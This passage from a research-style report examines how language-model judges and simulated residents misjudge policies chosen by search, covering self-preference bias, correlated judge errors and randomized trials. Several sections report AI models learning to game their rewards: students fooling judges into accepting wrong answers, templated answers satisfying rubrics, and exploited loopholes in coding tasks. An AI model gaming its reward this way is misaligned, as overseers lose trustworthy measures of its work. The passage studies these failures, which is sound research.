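Two further results suggest that the gap depends less on whether the student and judge share a model than on the conditions under which the judge works. When the student could reason step by step, it got 84% of the problems right before training, and the gap afterwards was about 9 percentage points instead of 74 because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the student's, it accepted only 1% of the wrong answers, down from 72%, although it was still the same model.

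That second remedy works because the judge can solve the problems. Zhou proves that if a judge independently commits to an answer and accepts only an exact match, it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. Before simulated residents read the optimizer's claims about a rule, the city could ask them to predict how many people would miss a deadline. But if their base model represents people as always filing on time, their independent predictions would repeat that mistake.

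A judge's mistakes about a whole category of questions can spread to an unrelated student just as well as to a related one. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A student earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. The judges came from several laboratories. When made strict, they tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

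A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former capitals that a Llama student gave in training. On questions it had never seen, the student then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it still knew them. To test whether the rejections caused the refusals, they took another grader, about as lenient as the answer key, and set its verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. Refusals rose from 5% with none of the 12 rejected to 90% with all of them rejected.

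The Qwen student, which shared a family with the judge, refused 82% of its former capitals under the same strict setting. The difference was larger under a more lenient setting, where the Qwen student refused 15% and the Llama student 88%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if related students learned a judge's mistakes more readily. But the Llama student was more sensitive to rejections in general, and lost 50% of its former capitals when rejections were random, compared with 19% for the Qwen student. There was also no Llama judge, so half the comparisons needed to estimate the lineage effect are again missing.

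Changing the judge's family would not have helped much here, because four judges from four laboratories mostly rejected the same correct answers. Of the correct answers that any one judge rejected, 76–88% were also rejected by at least two of the other three. Errors can therefore be strongly correlated even across unrelated models.

Errors about single answers did not spread in this way. In training, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to reward particular wrong answers from the students it had trained, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. For the city, this suggests that one lucky score for an odd rule would do little lasting harm. But low marks for a recognizable type of rule, such as benefits for the self-employed, could lead an optimizer to stop proposing that type, whatever model it runs on. The experiment concerns good answers that the judge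 rejects, so it is weaker evidence about bad rules that a simulator overrates.

### Favouritism in fixed comparisons

The most direct evidence on the effect of shared model family comes from judges comparing finished texts, without any policy search. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

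A simple way to look for favouritism is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than it supports others. But Qwen's answers were the best on average, so even an impartial judge would have supported them more. Awuni and colleagues split average support into parts:

support from judge j for family c = constant + judge effect + quality of c + interaction of j and c

The simple comparison mixes the last two terms. It made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge look unbiased. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and compared judges, checking, for example, whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen answers more than the other three judges did. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. All four judges showed some favouritism, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

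Much of this favouritism was associated with familiar wording. A judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. With other factors controlled, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. When the researchers also controlled for the probability the judge gave the text, the odds were about 12% higher. On the scale of their statistical model, this is a 61% reduction, from 0.299 to 0.116. They describe this as an association, not proof that familiarity causes the favouritism.

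Differences in answer quality do not seem to explain the result, because the family effect stayed about the same after controlling for human preferences on a subset of the pairs. The human judgments were noisy, so small differences in quality could have gone undetected. Family names may also be too crude a measure of relatedness. Awuni and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that judges favour models whose behaviour resembles their own.

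Judges do not always favour answers from their own model family. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected people's preferences between AI answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a generator from the same family, the judge favoured that generator. The bias was strongest for overall quality and for how natural the text sounded, which are more matters of taste than of fact.

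These results don't show that true welfare would start to fall sooner, because the judges compared a fixed set of answers and search strength never varied. A constant bonus doesn't affect which rule is chosen, so only the part of the bonus linked to familiar wording could.

Even a bias toward familiar wording need not create a turning point, where further search starts to lower true welfare. In the earlier Gaussian model, true welfare and the simulator's error each had a variance of 1, and a search through 100 candidates gave a true welfare of 1.77. If the bias adds an unrelated error with a variance of 0.25, true welfare at 100 candidates falls to 1.67 but still rises with further search. For the turning point to come sooner, familiar wording would have to be more common in bad rules, or the simulator would have to overrate a few very bad ones. To find out whether either happens, researchers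 would need to score the winners of short and long searches with both the judge and an answer key.

### When the user or the patient is simulated

The judges discussed so far rated answers, whereas a simulator plays the people affected. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks, such as helping a customer return an order, and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded on 75.9% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking, 67.8% with GPT-4o and 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Using GPT-4o for both parts therefore brought no advantage, although the results varied less between repeated runs.

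American participants who played the customer succeeded with the agent 45.2% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because people worked on only 18 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of success with GPT-4o as the customer, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average for those tasks was 50%. People's success rate was about 5 points lower overall, but the difference was much larger at some levels. On the tasks where simulated customers had failed all five times, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since five failures in a row can happen on a task that is only fairly hard.

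In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average reward of a newer agent, GPT-5.5, also depended on which model played the user, ranging from 0.644 to 0.796. A high reward did not indicate a good simulation. On telecom tasks, the agent earned 0.947 with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the user, although the benchmark scored these simulated users at 0.474 and 0.737, respectively. The simulated users' most common fault, revealing information too early, barely changed the agent's success rate.

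Both studies kept the agent fixed, so they show that a simulator can shift the score but not how the shift would grow during a search. By contrast, in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to talk with people who have dementia. A separate model simulated the patient. The rewards came partly from changes in the simulated patient's distress and resistance, and partly from a much larger Qwen3.5 judge that rated the conversations.

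Song and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another family, for the final evaluation so that a shared Qwen style could not inflate the scores, and they added a check with a DeepSeek judge. This guards against favouritism in the reported results but does not show how using a judge from the agent's own family affected training, because all the trained versions they compared used the same Qwen judge. Training a second set of agents against a judge from another family would have allowed that comparison. The researchers describe the patient's true welfare as hidden from the agent, and their evaluation relied on a model's ratings of simulated conversations.

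### What the experiments varied and measured

None of these experiments measured the welfare of real people. People compared texts in the studies by Awuni and colleagues and by Mikhailov and colleagues, and acted as customers in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, but nobody tracked how a decision affected their lives. The last column of the table refers to the four ways shared lineage might matter: more exploits among the proposals, repeated errors in checking, easier learning of the simulator's mistakes, and a constant bonus.

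| Study | What varied | What it measured | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Judge's family and size; student's size, all Qwen | Wrong answers accepted; accuracy | Exploits among proposals; learning mistakes |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | Starting model and reward model | Proxy and true reward | Learning, but not lineage specifically |
| Kim and Choi | Same base model, other family or larger judge | Shift in a planted preference | Learning mistakes |
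| Zhou | Judges of answers trained on self-approval | Wrong answers accepted; accuracy | Repeated errors in checking |
| Yue and Vance | Judge, its strictness and the student's family | Known answers refused; accuracy | Learning mistakes |
| Awuni and colleagues | Family of judge and of answer | Support in fixed comparisons | Constant bonus; familiar wording |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Judge, answer and language | Agreement with people's preferences | Constant bonus |
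| Seshadri and colleagues | Model playing the customer; real customers | Task success | Shift in scores |
| *UserProxyBench* | Model playing the user | Task reward; quality of simulated users | Shift in scores |
| Song and colleagues | Training method; family of the final judge | Ratings of simulated care | Constant bonus, as a precaution |

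## Estimating the gap with stand-in judges

Every problem in the mathematics experiments had an answer key, which showed when a student had fooled its judge. Benefit rules have no answer key, so to draw its curve the city needs a substitute for true welfare at every search strength. The substitute could be a stronger model or a second simulator. The city could also add a known bias to its simulator and treat the score without the bias as the truth. All of these methods can miss errors that the models share.

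### A stronger judge from another family

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language". The reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on questions from a different benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers. Claude, the gold judge, costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so the researchers could afford to use it for these checks but not at every training step.

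With the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores on medical questions rose at first. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score GPT-4o mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

The size of the difference between the judges means little, because one may be stricter, so Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the curves. A fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. They concede that the gold judge's errors might change during training. For example, Claude might give lower scores to a style that becomes more common, even if the answers are no worse. But they point out that the later answers increasingly followed templates that satisfied generic criteria.

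To counter this, they dropped a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut would raise the reward every time. This reduced the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points from its peak with about half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without this change. A city could similarly change the questions it asks its simulated residents each round.

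A stand-in that shares some of the simulator's errors is a more serious problem for the city, because the measured gap is only the difference between their errors:

simulated welfare − stand-in's score = simulator's error − stand-in's error

In the exploit model, one rule in 500 has a simulated score of 8 and a true welfare of −2. If the stand-in scored ordinary rules perfectly but gave each exploit a 1, it would be far more accurate than the simulator, but its curve would still peak at about 140 candidates instead of 40. A city that searched that far would get a true welfare of 0.91 instead of 1.26. If the stand-in gave each exploit a 3, its curve would never fall.

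Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) illustrate the risk in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained language models against reward models built on T5, an early Google language model. They then assessed the results with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human preferences, and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 assessment showed more overoptimization than the larger T5 model's did. A stand-in for the city's simulator should therefore use different local survey data as well as a different base model.

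### A bias planted on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the need for a gold judge by adding a flaw of their own to the reward:

biased score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The planted feature was one of four things: a set of specific words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model both graded the answers and checked for the feature. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for eight runs in total. Because they recorded the clean score separately, they could see how much of any improvement came from the bias.

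In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. The other two runs showed no exploitation, perhaps because the model rarely produced the feature in that kind of text.

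The onset came sooner when the feature was already more strongly associated with good answers. In the health run with the earliest onset, the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers early in training. In the health run with the latest onset, at step 460, the odds of the feature appearing in a good answer were 0.57 times the odds of it appearing in a bad one. If this holds for policies, the city's search would find a flaw sooner when it comes with something useful, such as a strict deadline in rules that also offer larger payments. Six runs are too few to be confident of the pattern.

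The clean score is still a language model's opinion, so it isn't the truth. The full gap has two parts, and the planted test measures only the first:

gap = planted bonus + the simulator's own error

The city could still use a planted bias to compare search methods. Suppose one in 500 proposed rules pays on a Tuesday, and the city gives those rules a bonus large enough to beat all others. Best-of-n would then select a Tuesday rule in 18% of searches with 100 candidates and 86% of searches with 1,000. A genetic search that selects one 86% of the time after scoring only 200 candidates would find this flaw as reliably as best-of-1,000.

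A planted bias is less useful for studying shared lineage. The city could compare how quickly a related and an unrelated optimizer learn to use the Tuesday bonus, but the bonus comes from a line of code rather than a gap in the simulator's training data. Sharing that gap would therefore not give an optimizer a prior tendency to propose Tuesday payments.

### Several simulators side by side

The city can also search against one simulator, A, and have another simulator, B, score the winners. B plays no part in the search. In the earlier Gaussian model, suppose B is as accurate as A and their errors have a correlation of ρ. For the selected rule, on average,

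A's score − B's score = (1 − ρ) × gap

If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the difference between the scores equals the gap. If their correlation is 0.39, the difference is only 61% of the gap. With 100 candidates, the gap is 1.77, but the city would measure 1.08.

True welfare never falls in this model, but the gap between the two simulators' scores widens throughout as search gets stronger. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that the search has passed the point where true welfare starts to fall. A fall in B's score would be better evidence of that.

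Eisenstein and colleagues studied such divergence in reward models. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

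The models' ratings differed much more for outputs selected by a search. Each reward model rated the outputs it had selected higher than the other models did. Models from the same pretraining run rated those outputs somewhat lower, and models from other pretraining runs rated them lower still. On two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Agreement fell further during reinforcement learning. A city that fine-tuned one base model three times would therefore see less disagreement than with three separately pretrained models, and could underestimate the gap.

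Researchers also combine several reward models into an *ensemble* and search against the combined score. Coste and colleagues, using artificial preference labels, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this can substantially reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. In one summarization test, the larger T5 judge rated the search's output above the original model's output in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

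Some failures persisted even with the more varied ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so averaging the scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models were small by current standards, but a search for unusual policies could cause the same problem.

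### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can rule out a shared error. Leaving aside constant offsets, each judge's score for a candidate is the candidate's true quality q plus that judge's error. Now choose any quantity h that varies from candidate to candidate and averages zero. Add it to true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

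score of judge j = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Every score stays the same, so the scores can't show which version of true quality is right.

For example, three simulators give scores of 72, 70 and 71 to a rule that requires monthly paperwork. The rule's true welfare may be 70, with errors of 2, 0 and 1, or it may be 40, with errors of 32, 30 and 31. The scores and the disagreement between the simulators are the same in both cases, so a better statistical method would not help. The city needs either a measurement from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

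Disagreement can even point the wrong way. For J judges with equal error variance σ² and an average error correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab show that the average disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, is

disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose three judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, their disagreement is 0.67 and the error variance of their average score is 0.33. If the correlation is 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.07 but the error variance of the average rises to 0.93. The low disagreement makes the second panel look far more reliable, even though its average score has nearly three times the error variance.

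### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The earlier formula for the error variance of an average can also be written as σ² divided by an *effective panel size*:

effective panel size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. With a correlation of ρ = 0.39, a panel of three judges has an effective size of 1.7, and a panel of nine has 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise the effective size above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

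These figures match a real panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges had an effective size of 2.18. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

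The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Using only the best judge from each family reduced the effective size to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced it, to 1.94. Some of the human labels were debatable, but the effective size was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

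Afrin and Shihab found something similar with reward models that scored free-form answers. When they measured errors against one held-out reward model, a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent models. They also tested a panel of five on school mathematics, where they could check the answers. Choosing among 32 answers by the panel's average score picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single member's score. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was detectably better than the plain average.

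The effective size also affects how far a search can go. The earlier selection bounds grow with √(log K), where K is the number of candidates. If the errors are Gaussian, the bound on how much the panel overrates the winner, apart from any constant offset, becomes

average overstatement ≤ σ × √(2 log K / effective panel size)

A single simulator searching 40 candidates has the same bound as a panel of effective size 1.7 searching about 500, or three independent simulators searching 64,000. The bound is an upper limit on ordinary errors, so searching 500 candidates may still be unsafe. If one rule in 500 is an exploit that fools the whole panel, a search of 500 would probably find one.

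### What two anchors add

Measuring a panel's shared error requires an anchor from outside the panel. If the anchor is noisy, its errors look like errors that all the judges share. If e is the panel's average error and η is the anchor's, the city can observe only e − η. When the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of this difference is Var(e) + Var(η), which overestimates Var(e).

Afrin and Shihab's figure of 1.5 effective judges may be too low for this reason. Four judges with an error correlation of 0.3 count as 2.1 effective judges, but they would appear to count as 1.5 if the variance of the anchor's noise were about 0.6 times that of a judge's error.

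Two anchors can remove this inflation. The city would calculate the panel's error twice, once against each anchor, and take the covariance of the two results:

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e)

The formula holds if the two anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's errors. Afrin and Shihab checked it on artificial data in which the true variance was 0.625. One noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

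Other language models probably would not meet the independence condition. Suppose the panel's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from a blind spot about paperwork that both anchors share. The blind spot cancels when the city subtracts each anchor's score from the panel's, so the estimated variance is only 0.4. If the anchors share an error that the panel does not make, the estimate is too high. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge. The city could use measured outcomes for real people as one anchor.

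Anchors from different model families may not measure the same thing. In one test, Afrin and Shihab used reward models from the Llama and Mistral families as anchors. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics answers but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, and benefit rules are more like those prompts than like mathematics.

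A variance estimate also needs a large sample before it can support a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that bounds how far the panel can overrate the winner of a search, and tested it on 80 mathematics problems, each with a pair of answers. The estimated error variance was typically about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The certificate was valid but uninformative, because its bounds were no tighter than those implied by the range of the scores. They calculated that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs. For the city, that would mean finding anchors for 200,000 benefit rules.

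### Predicting when exploitation begins

Recent studies have tried to forecast, before training starts, when a model will begin to exploit its reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied coding tasks and defined the onset as the step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. They tested their forecasting program on eight training set-ups it had not seen. Its estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates based on five real training runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

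Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made similar forecasts for language-model judges of mathematics answers. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, a score calculated before training ranked the first flaw to be exploited at the top. The judge's error rate alone did so in 6. They also recorded predictions for ten further runs in advance, and nine were right.

Both studies forecast the exploitation of flaws that the researchers could already detect. A city could use this approach for late-form clauses once it knew its simulator overrated them, but not for a flaw nobody had noticed. Exploitation may also set in long after the turning point. In the exploit model, true welfare peaks at about 40 candidates, but it takes about 350 for half of all searches to select an exploit.

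### A panel of three for the benefit rule

Suppose the city searches for rules that score well on simulator A, and scores the rules it finds with simulators B and C, which come from two other model families. The last column shows what the city can't see. All numbers are invented.

| Rule | A | B | C | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit tied to a foreign tax system | 84 | 55 | 52 | 50 |
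| Large payment, monthly paperwork | 82 | 80 | 81 | 48 |
| Tapered payment, automatic renewal | 81 | 80 | 79 | 78 |

The panel reveals the problem with the first rule because only A overrates it. The panel can't distinguish the second rule from the third because all three simulators assume that people file on time. If the city ranks the rules by average score, it adopts the one with monthly paperwork.

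The city could ask the panel to score the second rule again with one form a year instead of twelve. If the scores hardly changed, caseworkers who have seen people lose benefits over missed forms would recognize the problem. The panel would only have helped them find the error, and the evidence for it would come from their experience.

A panel can still make a longer search worthwhile. Suppose three-quarters of the exploits work only on A, and the city can use B and C to discard all of these without losing any ordinary rules. The exploit rate then falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, and the turning point moves from 40 candidates to about 130. Beyond that point, the panel's scores don't reveal that true welfare is falling, because the remaining exploits work on all three simulators and all three scores keep rising.

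The same limit applies if the city uses the panel to test whether shared lineage matters. It could run one optimizer related to A and one unrelated to any of the three simulators, then compare how B and C score the winners at each search strength. Suppose the related optimizer writes exploits four times as often as the other. If those exploits fool only A, and the simulators' ordinary errors are unrelated, B's and C's scores will peak at about 13 candidates for the related optimizer and 40 for the unrelated one. If the exploits fool all three simulators, the scores won't fall for either optimizer, and the city could wrongly conclude that lineage makes no difference.

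## Estimating the gap from a small number of real outcomes

Adding more simulators cannot reveal an error they all share, so the city eventually has to try some rules on real people. Testing only the rule chosen by the longest search would not show whether a shorter search would have done better, so the city learns more by dividing the same number of people among rules chosen after searches of different lengths.

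### A trial with checkpoints

The city runs its search at several strengths, such as n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, then freezes the winning rules, the simulator and the definition of well-being. It assigns the rules at random to groups of eligible residents, keeps one more group on today's rule, and surveys everyone after a year. Because the assignment is random, any difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the rules. The gap at each strength is the simulated average well-being minus the measured average.

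The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If d is that difference in standard deviations of individual well-being, then

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 392 people per group.

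Suppose residents' well-being has a standard deviation of 20 points, and true welfare is 50, 57, 60, 58 and 53 at n = 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, as in the invented curve from the start. Detecting the 10-point difference between n = 1 and n = 100 takes 63 people per group, and detecting the 7-point fall from n = 100 to n = 10,000 takes 128. The 2-point fall from n = 100 to n = 1,000 takes 1,568. The city can therefore detect a large fall with a small sample. Finding the exact peak takes a much larger one, but the city can usually do without it.

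A city may have to give everyone in a neighbourhood the same rule. It then needs to survey more people, because neighbours resemble one another and each extra person from the same neighbourhood adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number surveyed per neighbourhood and ρ is the share of the variation in well-being that lies between neighbourhoods. With 50 people surveyed per neighbourhood and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the required number rises from 392 to about 776, in 16 neighbourhoods.

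### Several searches at each strength

These figures assume that all searches of the same strength find the same rule, but they can find very different ones. In the exploit model, 18% of searches through 100 candidates select an exploit, and the rest find a good ordinary rule. If the city ran one such search and tested the selected rule on 10,000 people, it would measure that rule precisely but still know little about other searches of that strength.

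The error in the average for one strength has two sources:

squared standard error = (variance between winning rules) / R + (variance between people) / N

R is the number of independent searches and N is the total number of people. If one unit in the exploit model equals 4 points of well-being, the winners at n = 100 have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The standard error is 6.5 points with 392 people on a single rule, and 2.5 points with the same people divided among eight rules from eight searches. Repeating a search takes only computing time, but each search needs fresh candidates, because eight searches through the same proposals would return the same rule.

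The city should run more searches at the strengths where winners differ most. In the exploit model, the best division of 20 searches among n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 is roughly 4, 4, 6 and 6. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses the similar problem of how to divide a fixed budget for human answers among several survey questions before anyone has answered them.

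### Correcting for a selected winner

After the trial, the city will want to adopt whichever policy did best, which brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) develops a correction and applies it to JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other 12 showed little effect. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135, not clearly different from zero.

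In simulations based on JOBSTART, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high by a median of nearly $2,000. But the correction changed the actual San Jose estimate by at most $3, because San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites. Something besides luck must explain the failed replication, perhaps the original programme's close ties to local employers. A city that corrects for the winner's curse could also have an accurate estimate for its pilot district and still find that the policy does worse than expected elsewhere.

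The correction is larger when the runner-up's score is closer to the winner's. Suppose the best rule in the city's trial scores 60, and every rule's score has a standard error of 1. The method finds the true value at which the winner's estimate, counting only cases where it beats the runner-up's score, would fall above 60 as often as below it. The corrected estimate is 59.97 if the runner-up scored 58, and about 58.9 if it scored 59.5.

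The margin of error also widens when the top candidates have similar estimates. When Andrews and colleagues selected neighbourhoods by how well their poor children did in later life, the average confidence interval widened from 1.13 to 21.46 percentile points when it had to be valid for the particular neighbourhoods selected. A hybrid method that is valid on average across possible selections gave an average interval of 3.58 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid intervals wider than necessary in its own simulations.

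The correction assumes that each estimate is unbiased before selection and has roughly normal errors of known size. Estimates from a randomized trial nearly meet these assumptions, but a simulator's scores do not. Averaging over 1,000 simulated residents leaves very little random error, so if a mistake the residents share raised a score by 20 points, the correction would barely change it.

Another remedy is to choose the winner with one half of the data and estimate its effect with the other. This removes the bias, but choosing with less data leads to worse choices. In the JOBSTART simulations, splitting the data lowered the true effect of the selected site by more than a quarter. The city avoids most of this loss if it selects rules by simulated score and uses trial participants only to evaluate them. It loses this advantage if it retrains the simulator on the trial results and then measures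 the gap on the same rules, so it should leave some of the tested rules out of the retraining. Otherwise, the simulator would look accurate because it had just been fitted to those rules.

### Adding simulated answers to human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few real answers with many simulated ones. In its simplest form,

estimate = average simulated answer (many people) + average of (real − simulated) answer (few people)

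If the simulated answers are 10 points too high on average, the last term is about −10 and removes the bias. The estimate becomes more precise if the differences between real and simulated answers vary less than the real answers do. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) expresses this benefit as an effective sample size of about n / (1 − R²), where n is the number of real answers and R² is the share of their variation that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.2, 392 real answers give an effective sample size of about 490.

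Language models have fallen well short of that figure. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people for the predictions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey years raised the effective sample size for averages by 12.2% on health questions and 7.5% on opinions. The best language models raised it by less than 3%, so the city's 392 people would count as about 403. Hullman and colleagues report gains of up to 13% and 14% from two other studies. Language models are more useful when no past answers exist, as in a city with a new kind of benefit rule. GPT-5-mini predicted how people rate their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 respondents.

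The method requires that the people who gave real answers represent the same population as the simulated people, that the predictions were not fitted to those answers, and that there are enough real answers to estimate the correction. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum, because the number needed depends on factors such as the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup matters.

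The requirement of a common population applies to the rules as well as the people, and a policy search easily breaks it. In the invented curve, the simulator's average error is zero for rules proposed without a search and 15 points for winners at n = 1,000. A correction measured on rules proposed without a search would therefore remove none of the 15 points. The city needs real outcomes for winners at every search strength where it wants to estimate the gap.

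Even then, simulated scores can make the estimate worse. Suppose the city runs hundreds of searches at n = 100, scores all the winners in simulation and tries eight of them on people. In the exploit model, the highest scores belong to the worst rules, so the difference between real and simulated welfare has about four times the variance of real welfare alone. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that weights the simulated part to minimize the variance, which prevents such losses in large samples, but eight rules are too few to choose that weight reliably.

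### An estimate from robotics

Robotics has a similar problem, since engineers often train a robot's controller in a physics simulator and the training exploits the simulator's mistakes. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate part of the damage without using real data. They create many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction and delays, and train a controller on a sample of them. The *simulation optimization bias* is

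bias = average best score on a sample of simulators − best average score over all possible simulators

It is never negative, because the best controller for a particular sample is partly fitted to that sample's peculiarities.

Nobody can compute this bias directly, so the method estimates a related quantity. It trains one candidate controller and several reference controllers, each on a different sample of simulators. It then runs the candidate on each reference's simulators and measures how far it falls short of that reference. If a cautious upper estimate of the average shortfall exceeds a chosen limit, training starts again with more simulators. Controllers trained this way mostly worked on two real balancing machines. A controller trained in a single fixed simulator succeeded in 2 of 40 trials on one machine and in none of 10 on the other.

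A city could vary its simulated residents in the same way, by changing how often they miss deadlines or how much they value cash. It could then reject rules that do well under one set of assumptions but badly under another, before involving any real residents. But Muratore and colleagues assume that the real world lies within the range of simulators, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee. Suppose simulated residents file between 97% and 99.5% of forms on time, depending on the simulator. With monthly forms, between 69% and 94% of them keep the benefit for a year. At the 95% rate used earlier for real residents, only 54% keep it. The estimated bias could therefore be close to zero even though nearly half of real recipients lose the benefit within a year.

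### Where real outcomes are available

A year-long trial of benefit rules is the most relevant source of real outcomes and the most expensive. Other settings provide them sooner.

| Setting | What it offers | Where it falls short for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economic games | Real choices for real money, within hours; many rules can be tried | Small stakes and a narrow range of rules |
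| Survey experiments with known effects | Many measured effects at no extra cost | Mostly opinions; the simulator may know the results |
| Past reforms with credible causal estimates | Effects on people's actual lives | Few reforms, none of them chosen by the search |
| Local pilots | The city's own rules and residents | Slow, costly and small |

Koster and colleagues and the AI Economist project have already had people play games under rules found by policy search, but only under the rules from the end of the search. Also testing rules saved at several search strengths would be a modest addition to either experiment.

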